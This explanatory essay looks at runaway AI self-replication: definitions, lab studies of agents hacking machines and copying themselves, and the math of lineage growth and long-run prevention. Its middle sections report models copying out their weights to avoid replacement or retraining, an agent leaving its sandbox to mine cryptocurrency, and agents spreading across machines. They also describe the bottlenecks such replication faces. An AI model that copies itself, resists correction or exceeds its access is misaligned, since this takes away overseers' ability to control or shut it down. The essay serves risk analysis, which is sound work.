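# What it would take to keep the world permanently free of runaway AI replication

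## What is runaway AI replication, and what would count as keeping the world free of it?

Runaway AI replication is the spread of an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine, without human control, faster than people remove the copies. It is one form of what researchers call loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely and how severe such an event would be. Even people alarmed by the prospect place it in the future. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who want immediate regulation of AI systems that can evolve, wrote in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that "we are still before the catastrophic event".

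### Weights, agents and copies

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and large enough hardware can run the model. Some companies guard their weights and sell only access over the internet. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Publication cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a May meeting of more than 100 participants, notes that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

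A model on its own only turns input into output, usually text. To act, it needs a program around it, which engineers call scaffolding. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a study of thirty models, describes the usual scaffolding, which takes the model through a loop of planning, acting and observing until the task is complete and gives it tools for typing commands into a computer's operating system. An AI model set up this way to take actions on computers over many steps is called an agent.

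An agent consists of files, which can be copied perfectly. Getting a model to run on a new machine means entering commands, reading error messages and trying again, which is the sort of work people build agents to do. Software that can run itself can therefore, in principle, spread itself. In practice, a copy needs a machine, and somebody owns that machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points to further barriers for the strongest systems: a rogue one would have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and might then need a lot of specialised equipment to run them.

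Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a complete copy includes the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs to run). *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical treatment of AI populations from Harvard, uses a stricter criterion, counting a new member only when it is active and able to help add further members. Moving a weights file to a new server therefore doesn't count. An agent and its subagents count as one member as long as they all act as one system.

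A lineage consists of a first copy and all the copies that descend from it. It includes changed copies because an agent may rewrite its instructions, tools or stored notes and pass the edits on. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to look past a model's capability and ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their proposed assessment checks whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, and how those changes arise. It also examines the pressures that favour some variants over others and the system's access to the outside world through means such as browsers and cloud accounts.

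### How fast a lineage grows

Two numbers describe the growth of a lineage. The reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it or it fails. A lineage tends to grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The doubling time is how long a growing lineage takes to double in size. A lineage with a reproduction number of 2 might double in an hour or in a year, depending on how long each copy takes to make new ones.

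If the number of copies doubles every three days, it doubles ten times in a 30-day month, so one copy becomes 1,024. At that pace there would be about a million copies after two months and a billion after three. Long before the third month ended, the copies would have run short of free hardware or people would have begun a serious effort to remove them, so the billion is not a realistic forecast.

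Crawley and Tanaka's basic equation shows where a doubling time comes from. In each interval of length τ (tau), every copy makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ (kappa) copies on average. Over the same interval the lineage loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, because they exhaust their computing budgets, lose access to their machines, or run into defenders who shut them down. Starting from N(0) copies, the expected number after a time t is

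N(t) = N(0) × e^((κq − μ)t/τ)

The lineage grows exponentially when κq exceeds μ, because additions outpace losses, and shrinks when κq is less than μ. A copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so the reproduction number is κq/μ. The doubling time is τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ).

Suppose, for illustration, that the interval is one day, each success adds one copy, and 33% of attempts succeed. The outcome then depends on the share of copies that the lineage loses each day.

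| Copies lost per day | Reproduction number | Pace | Expected copies after 30 days, starting from one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.3 | doubles every 3 days | about 1,000 |
| 20% | 1.65 | doubles every 5.3 days | about 50 |
| 40% | 0.83 | halves every 10 days | about 0.1 |

Doubling the loss rate from 10% to 20% cuts the month's total by a factor of 20, but the lineage still grows. At 40%, it shrinks slowly. If the lineage had 1,000 copies when defenders reached that rate, about 120 would remain a month later.

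The equation assumes that machines, credentials and other resources stay plentiful. Crawley and Tanaka note that if these resources become scarce, κ has to vary with the size of the population, and growth slows as the available hardware runs out. Losses might also rise, since a large population is easier to detect than a small one.

### What does not count as runaway

Large numbers alone do not make replication runaway. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently deployed about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known question about the equations of fluid flow. That was ordinary authorised copying, in which a company decides how many agents to start. Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings by who controls reproduction. In the "breeder" setting, humans choose which systems get copied, while in the "ecosystem" setting, copying and selection happen in the open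 with nobody in charge. The philosopher Boudry makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, between domestication and "going feral". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller's team recommends that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, "absolute and complete".

It can be unclear whether replication was authorized. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents have to balance the load on a computing service, and starting more copies is a natural way to do that. Somebody approved the task without approving each copy. A reasonable criterion for such cases is whether the people responsible can still find and stop every copy.

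A single unauthorised copy would be a serious incident and good evidence of what the agent can do, but it is not runaway replication. If someone deletes the copy before it makes more, its reproduction number is zero.

The nearest existing thing to runaway AI replication is the computer worm, a program that spreads across a network without anyone's help. A traditional worm can spread only by the methods its author wrote into it, so defenders can stop its spread by blocking those methods. An AI agent can notice that a method has failed and try another, so a fix that would stop a worm may only delay an agent and its copies. This is true whether a person releases the agent on purpose or the agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats these as two threats and calls the deliberately released kind "AI worms". Either can become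 runaway replication once nobody is able to call the copies back.

### Where the concern came from

The idea took its present form in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a test of language models by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The paper introduced the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and, unlike a worm with fixed code, recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

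Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still help assess the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights, since the model would then not need to escape.

Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which they judged easier than ARA. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to adapting an open model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that such tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. GPT-4 and that version of Claude are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the definition of ARA has held up better.

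ARA began as something to measure, and AI companies treated it that way. Past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which abilities call for extra safeguards, both listed autonomous replication. In November 2024, METR returned to the subject with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which shifted the focus from measuring the ability to the danger it poses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which cites METR's 2024 work, argues that other dangerous abilities make existing risks worse, while autonomous replication lets AI systems operate beyond human oversight altogether. It argues that shutting down servers would no longer work, and that copies better at hiding or earning money would crowd out the rest until human control became impossible to restore.

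That last step needs a lineage that survives for some time. Selection would have very little effect on a population that defenders clear out within a week. The current dispute is roughly about this step. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a high-level threat but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how near it is. They reply that models have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, and that waiting for certainty would violate the precautionary principle.

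### What "permanently free" would mean

People could mean several things by keeping the world free of runaway replication, and some are far harder to achieve than others.

The strictest standard is that no AI ever escapes, meaning that no self-replicating copy ever gets onto machines its makers do not control. One copy on one rented server for an hour would violate this standard. A looser standard allows escapes but not establishment. A lineage is established when it has enough copies that chance losses are unlikely to end it, and many small lineages would die out by chance before reaching that point.

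Crawley and Tanaka suggest that the boundary could be sharper than luck alone would make it. If agents pool their work, a larger group may succeed more often, so q rises with population size instead of staying constant. The population can then have a critical size below which the lineage declines and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern in animals the strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion and don't claim numerical precision, so it isn't suitable for estimating a real threshold. It does suggest that harmless behaviour in a small group is weak evidence that a large group would also be harmless.

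Once a lineage has become established, defenders can still aim for eradication or suppression. Eradication means removing every copy, everywhere, so that the lineage cannot return without a new escape. Suppression means keeping it small or shrinking without removing every copy. In epidemiology, *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) reserves "eradication" for a permanent, worldwide reduction to zero, and uses "control" for holding a disease at a locally acceptable level through measures that have to continue. It also gives the fraction of a population that vaccination must protect to stop a disease with reproduction number R, which is 1 − 1/R. By the same formula, defenders would have to block about 70% of new copies of the three-day lineage above, which has a reproduction number of 3.3. Under suppression, they would have to keep doing so for as long as any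 copy survived, because if they stopped, a single survivor could grow back to 1,000 copies in a month.

The goal is that no lineage ever becomes established or, if one does, that people eradicate it. Preventing escapes helps, but an escape that dies out before a lineage becomes established is not a failure. Suppressing an established lineage is not enough, however well it works, because the lineage still exists. A convenient measure of success is the annual failure chance, the probability that in a given year a lineage becomes established and is not eradicated.

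"Permanently" means that the world must stay free of runaway replication with no end date. Klepac and colleagues' definition of eradication requires that no risk of reintroduction remains. AI can't meet that condition, because people will go on running capable models after any clean-up, and each of those models is a possible source of the next escape. The goal is closer to what epidemiologists call elimination, in which cases fall to zero in one region and work may have to continue to keep them there, except that here the region is the whole world.

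The conditions will change over time. More capable agents raise q, and better detection raises μ. Crawley and Tanaka warn that gains in capability may lower the critical population size, so each new generation of models needs a fresh estimate. Open-weight models accumulate because nobody can withdraw them. Governments also change, so a permanent arrangement would have to outlast the ones that set it up. It would also have to bind companies and states that have no advanced AI today.

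Success may weaken the effort that produced it. Klepac and colleagues describe how people stop feeling at risk when measles becomes rare, so vaccine refusal spreads and outbreaks follow. They also observe that targets in the last stage of a disease campaign usually have a deadline, because nobody can maintain such intense work indefinitely. Keeping AI lineages out has no deadline, so it would have to rest on a level of effort that people can keep up.

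## How close are AI models to copying themselves without help?

How hard it is to prevent runaway replication depends first on how well AI agents can copy themselves. As of late 2026, they can do it in experiments where researchers tell them to and leave the target machines unprotected. On one such test, the success rate rose from almost zero to about 80% within a year. But none of the main experiments included defenders trying to stop the agent, and there is much less evidence that agents copy themselves without being told to.

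### Two early tests that disagreed

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four parts of autonomous replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. They tested five leading models. The models completed many of the components and were improving fast, but the team concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

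RepliBench scores can make a model seem better at copying itself than it is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but this counts a task as done if any of ten tries works. An agent with a 7% chance on each try would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93^10). The tasks were also separate, so no agent had to carry the result of one into the next. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete an eight-step job only 43% of the time.

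At about the same time, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead gave each agent the whole job of producing a running copy of itself, in a permissive setting where it already had access to the machine it needed. Of 32 AI systems, 11 succeeded. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, did so in 70% of attempts.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies by how well they support the claims people draw from them. The review rates the Fudan tests as "weakly plausible" evidence of autonomous replication and RepliBench as "weakly implausible". Its overall verdict on replication is "speculative". The two studies conflict less than those grades suggest, because Fudan's researchers tested whether agents could copy themselves once they had a machine, while RepliBench also tested whether they could get one. The review's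 verdict rests on these two studies from 2025, so it doesn't cover the larger experiments of 2026.

Meanwhile, AI companies were giving replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category in 2025, and it no longer holds up the company's releases.

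### From 6% to 81% on an easy target

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from the research group Palisade, tested hacking and copying as a single task. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, which ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one fairly easy flaw. The agent then had to leave a model and its scaffolding on the second machine, with the model answering requests. The team ran more than 1,000 trials over the whole project.

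The results for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task, were as follows.

| Model | Release | Runs | Got full control of the target | Left a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

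If the four refusals count as failures, the figure for Opus 4.6 is 72%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

The rise came from improvement at the routine steps after the break-in. Better hacking can't explain it, because Opus 4 already got into the target every time. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights to the new machine. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but couldn't get the model to respond. Opus 4.6 mostly managed both.

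The 81% figure measures how well Opus 4.6 sets up another developer's model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their weights, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no file of their own to copy, and the researchers gave them an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install instead. A lineage that began this way would consist of Qwen copies. When that Qwen model attempted the whole task itself, it succeeded in only 19% of the runs it didn't refuse.

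The open-weight models did copy themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, is small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and it left a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4 (33%). The researchers then ran it on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. Of the published results described here, this one best fits the definition of self-replication, although it is one chain of three copies.

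Success rates for longer chains were low. In a separate series, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Even a 6% rate could keep a lineage going, because the reproduction number also depends on how many attempts each copy gets before someone removes it. A copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor at 6%, compared with one or two at 81%. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would fit into a day if there were always another weak machine within reach.

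The agents in Palisade's test needed a target with a large GPU, and they knew its address from the start. On the real internet, they would have to find such a machine themselves. Palisade's researchers did not test whether agents could do this, and they suspect that it is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If only one in 1,000 of the machines an agent tried were suitable, its 81% success rate would fall to about 0.08% per machine. A copy would then have to try more than 1,200 machines, on average, to produce one new copy, although it could rule most of them out quickly.

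### A worm on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens when many copies work at once. The team, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines resembling a company's mix of servers, workstations and small devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers gave it no means of hiding and have withheld important parts of its design.

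On average, the agent and its copies correctly identified the flaws on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and set up a running copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. A typical run reached five generations, and two runs reached seven. More than half of the break-in attempts failed, but the worm still spread because other copies came back to the difficult machines and tried something else. A single-agent test like Palisade's can't capture this effect.

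Most of those copies were incomplete, because only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the others, the copy was only the agent's program, which sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for every copy, including those on the five GPU machines, on one shared pool of GPUs. They tested model setup separately on machines with real GPUs, where the agent set up the model along with everything else in 22 of 32 attempts.

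The researchers also had to help with installation, because the model kept making mistakes when it prepared a new machine on its own. They wrote tools to handle the routine parts, and with these the agent installed itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

The number of copies rose in roughly a straight line, not at the exponential rate that makes runaway replication alarming, and then levelled off as easy targets ran out. But a network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a network of millions.

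### Cheap devices instead of data centres

Servers with large GPUs are scarce, and their owners tend to watch them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, both at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a lineage of AI copies could do without these servers. They ran several experiments, each covering part of the question.

One experiment tested only hardware, not replication, because the researchers installed the model themselves. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split an open model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across them, since no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a detailed Chinese account of the study. At that rate, a 1,000-token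 answer takes about 43 minutes.

In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model had to get a second small model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types, including a Mac, a developer's circuit board and a PC with a gaming graphics card. On its own, the model succeeded at this kind of installation 45% of the time. When each attempt started with notes from the previous one, later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time. Access to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions for it.

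The notes could let a lineage improve as it spreads. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) points out that a model that replicates only by copying its weights file does not evolve. Inherited notes avoid that limit, and Zhou and Freeman's result is a small laboratory example of a lineage improving without any change to its weights.

The last experiment combined the steps on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Stronger models could also complete the sequence. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, the only ones that might fit on such devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

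That seems to conflict with Palisade's result, in which a 27-billion-parameter model completed a whole chain. The machines probably explain the difference. Palisade's targets were standard rented servers with ample memory and the GPUs that AI software is designed for. Cheap devices vary much more, and getting a model to run on them takes more improvisation.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. It would also have little computing power. Kimwolf, an ordinary criminal network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines, most of them off-brand TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, they could hold about 133,000 copies, and a lineage that doubled every three days would reach that number in about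 seven weeks if nothing slowed it down. Yet all those devices together would have roughly the computing power of 40 high-end data-centre chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

### The sceptics' case

Criticism of the Anthropic study came within a day. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that it still fell short of the headline. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that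 the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so nothing really replicated itself.

Palisade had received a similar response in May. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the AI consultant Jeff Watkins described the result as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached". Both also had practical doubts. Most of the agents copied a weights file of about 119 gigabytes, and moving files that large around a monitored network would attract attention. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) argues that the danger Anthropic warned of is less novel than it seems.

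These objections don't apply equally to every experiment.

| Experiment | What the agent installed | Could the copy carry on? | What made it easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fudan University | itself | not part of the test | the agent already had access |
| Palisade, open-weight models | itself, complete | yes, over three steps | one easy flaw, no defences, known address |
| Palisade, closed models | an open-weight Qwen model | yes, at Qwen's lower success rate | the same |
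| Guan and colleagues | its program; the model too in a separate test | yes, for up to seven generations | a flaw in every machine, no defences, ready-made installation tools |
| Zhou and Freeman | a small Llama model | only with GLM-5.2 in control | no password |

The complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere applies to the GLM-5.2 trials, in which the agent installed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could not have done the job itself. It also applies to Palisade's closed models and most of the Toronto copies, but not to Palisade's small Qwen model, which moved its own weights at every step and needed nothing from the machine it had left.

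All of the studies used weakly secured targets, so their success rates can't be read as forecasts for the open internet. The trend is less affected. Opus 4 already got through the weak security every time, so the rise to 81% reflects improvement at the steps that come after breaking in. That improvement would be just as real against stronger security, but an agent that couldn't break in would never get to use it. Security also varies by type of machine. Kimwolf took over more than two million devices without any AI, which suggests that Kurtzer's missing password is not far from ordinary conditions for cheap TV boxes. Nobody has shown anything comparable for GPU servers. So the machines that are easy to take over can run only weak models, slowly, while those that can run strong models are few and better guarded. A lineage would need small models to improve or large GPUs to become common, and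 both are happening.

The point about file sizes is sound for large models on office networks but weaker elsewhere. Large transfers are routine in data centres that do AI work, and Palisade's chain crossed three continents in under three hours. A small model takes up only a few gigabytes, though it would be unusual for a TV box to send even that much to its neighbours, and internet providers could notice. It is unclear whether anyone would notice in time, because Guan and colleagues ran no active defences and Palisade's targets had none. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

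The remaining objection is that the agents were instructed to copy themselves, which is true of every experiment described so far. This does not matter if a person releases a self-copying agent on purpose, which Watkins considers the more realistic danger. But it is the central issue for agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative.

### Would an agent copy itself unasked?

Researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. To measure the tendency, they put an agent in a situation where copying itself would be useful and watch whether it does so unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarizes the main results.

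Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to software that manages programs across many machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. But as in the earlier load-balancing test, a model that starts extra copies in such a setting may have misjudged what it was authorized to do, without having any goal of spreading.

A threat to the model itself can also trigger copying attempts. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The difference shows how much the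 behaviour depended on the scenario the researchers had created. Both studies also concern a single move to a safer place, not a chain of successive copies.

Without that sort of prompting, there are fewer reports of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though its measure of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Agents have broken rules for other purposes. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. So the claim by Müller and colleagues that models have already copied themselves without explicit prompting fairly describes some experiments, but it doesn't establish that models are generally inclined to do so.

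In theory, training AI agents for long tasks may reward self-preservation as a side effect, because an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, whatever the task is. AI companies are training agents for such tasks. The Toronto experiment offers a modest hint of how this might look. The agent was still pursuing the goal the researchers had set, but several times, after an attempt to spread had failed, it rewrote its own code, though nobody had told it to improve itself.

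Some models also refuse to take part. In Palisade's first-step runs, the larger Qwen model refused 77 times out of 124, usually on the grounds that the break-in was unauthorised, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. Refusals would slow a chain of copies, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies. At the third step of the Qwen series, 327 of 421 runs ended in refusal, which cuts the success rate from 6% to a little over 1%. But the same model never refused in 114 runs at the second step, so refusal rates varied greatly with the circumstances. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, refused only 4 times in 40. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

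## Why is preventing something forever harder than preventing it once?

In experiments, AI agents can already copy themselves onto weakly secured machines, and they are getting better at it. Keeping lineages of self-copying AI from taking hold will require defences that work every year. If a company runs a single risky test with a 1% chance of an escape, the danger from that test ends when the test does. Ongoing prevention, like the barrier against screwworm flies in Central America, has no end point, so even a small chance of failure each year adds up.

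Let h be the annual failure chance. If h stays the same and one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of lasting T years without a failure is

(1 − h)^T

If the risk of runaway AI replication is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to be about 0.1%.

| Annual failure chance | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
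| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting h, the annual risk of runaway replication, by a factor of ten lets the world go about ten times as long with the same odds of avoiding it. But if h stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of having avoided runaway replication falls toward zero as the years pass.

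Short lapses can undo long stretches of good work. Suppose the world holds h at 0.1% for 95 years of a century, but a war or a budget crisis lets it rise to 5% for the other five. The chance of lasting the century is then 70%, compared with 90% if h had stayed at 0.1% throughout, and the five bad years contribute more than twice as much risk as the 95 good ones. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes the same point about human extinction, where a few irresponsible generations can account for most of the total risk. Thorstad adds that each generation has little power to monitor or punish later ones.

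### Where the annual chance comes from

A lineage has to get past several obstacles before it counts as a failure, so h is roughly a product of three factors:

h ≈ E × p × f

Here E is the number of escapes in a year, p is the chance that an escape leads to an established lineage, and f is the chance that people fail to eradicate an established lineage. With five escapes a year, a 2% chance of establishment and a 10% chance that eradication fails, h is 5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1%. Strictly, the product is the expected number of failures per year, but when it is small it almost equals the chance of at least one failure. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the three.

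Halving any one factor halves h, so the formula alone gives no reason to prioritise one over another. To get from 1% to 0.1%, the world could cut escapes from five a year to one every two years. Cutting each of the three factors by a little more than half, to about 2.3 escapes a year, a 0.9% chance of establishment and a 4.6% chance that eradication fails, would have the same effect and may well be easier.

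Improving some factors has a wider effect than improving others. People have to prevent escapes separately at each source, and every new AI company or published model adds another source. Better detection and removal lower p and f for every lineage, including one from a source nobody had thought of. Unusually, the establishment chance can also drop to zero.

### Why a first copy might come to nothing

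Mathematicians use a branching process to work out how often a small lineage dies out by chance. In this model, each member leaves a random number of successors, independently of the others. Suppose the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent chance events, with a mean of 2. Then about 13.5% of copies leave no successor, 27% leave one, 27% leave two and the rest leave more.

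Let R be the reproduction number and q the chance that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. The lineage dies out exactly when every branch founded by the first copy's successors dies out. With k successors, the chance of that is q^k, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

If each copy makes two successors on average (R = 2), the probability q that a single copy's line dies out is about 0.20. Two thirds of that is the chance that the first copy leaves no successor. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is q^10, or about one in eight million using the unrounded value of q.

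| Reproduction number | One copy's lineage dies out | Ten copies' lineages all die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.00001% |

The exact figures depend on the Poisson assumption. If copies replicate and defenders remove them at steady rates, some copies last much longer than others and do most of the copying. The chance of dying out is then 1/R, or 50% for R = 2. The threshold is R = 1 under either assumption.

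In the Poisson model, a 2% chance of establishment corresponds to a reproduction number of about 1.01. If slightly better agents raised that number to 1.1, the chance of establishment would rise to 18% and the annual chance of failure to more than 8%. If slightly better defences pushed it below 1, both chances would be zero, however many escapes there were. This is a strong reason to work on lowering the reproduction number.

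The case is weaker if escapes vary a lot. An average p of 2% could also mean that one escape in 40 has a reproduction number of 2 and the rest are harmless. Cutting that reproduction number to 1.8 would lower p only to 1.8%. Defenders would then gain more from finding out where the dangerous escapes come from.

Even a reproduction number below 1 allows some unauthorised copying. At 0.9, each escape produces ten copies on average, counting the first, before the lineage ends. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even when every lineage is dying out, if an expanding population of authorised agents keeps starting new lineages. The lifetime total stays finite only if the number of new escapes, summed over all generations, is also finite. Each extra copy is another chance for a change that lifts the reproduction number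 above 1. Cadotte compares this to an animal virus that spreads poorly among people but gets repeated chances to adapt to them.

Defences that each work alone can fail when defenders switch between them. Suppose that under one set of rules, each copy on a server makes two copies on home devices, while copies on home devices make none. Under another set, each copy on a home device makes two on servers, while copies on servers make none. Either set would end the lineage within two generations if it stayed in place. But if defenders alternate between them at the wrong moments, the lineage doubles every generation. Cadotte proves that such cases exist and that a single limit on growth prevents them if it holds under every set of rules.

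The branching model also assumes that copies don't help one another. Crawley and Tanaka give a numerical example in which cooperation creates a critical size of about 463 agents. Any larger group grows, while a group of 16 shrinks. They chose the inputs for illustration, but 16 is also the largest group in OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks. If cooperation works this way, 500 copies that escape together are much more dangerous than 500 that escape one at a time.

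### Many small actors

The number of escapes depends on how many people could cause one. If 1,000 organisations run capable agents and each has a 0.5% chance of an escape per year, the world can expect five escapes a year. Each organisation would average 200 years between escapes and could reasonably think of itself as careful.

Some escapes would be deliberate, and good intentions don't rule them out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who each have the power to take some action and who all want the best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good (a different p from the establishment chance), the chance that at least one of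 N people goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In their main example, the harm from acting is as large as a typical error in estimating it, so each person has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic. Their historical examples include the grazier Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

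Publishing the weights of a capable model fits this pattern, as would releasing a self-copying agent to demonstrate a danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such an estimate. Laws help within a country, but the same problem returns between countries, because the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

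Agreements that need everyone to take part have a related problem, because any one party can spoil them. If each of 190 countries had an independent 99% chance of keeping to a rule in a given year, the chance that all of them did would be about 15%.

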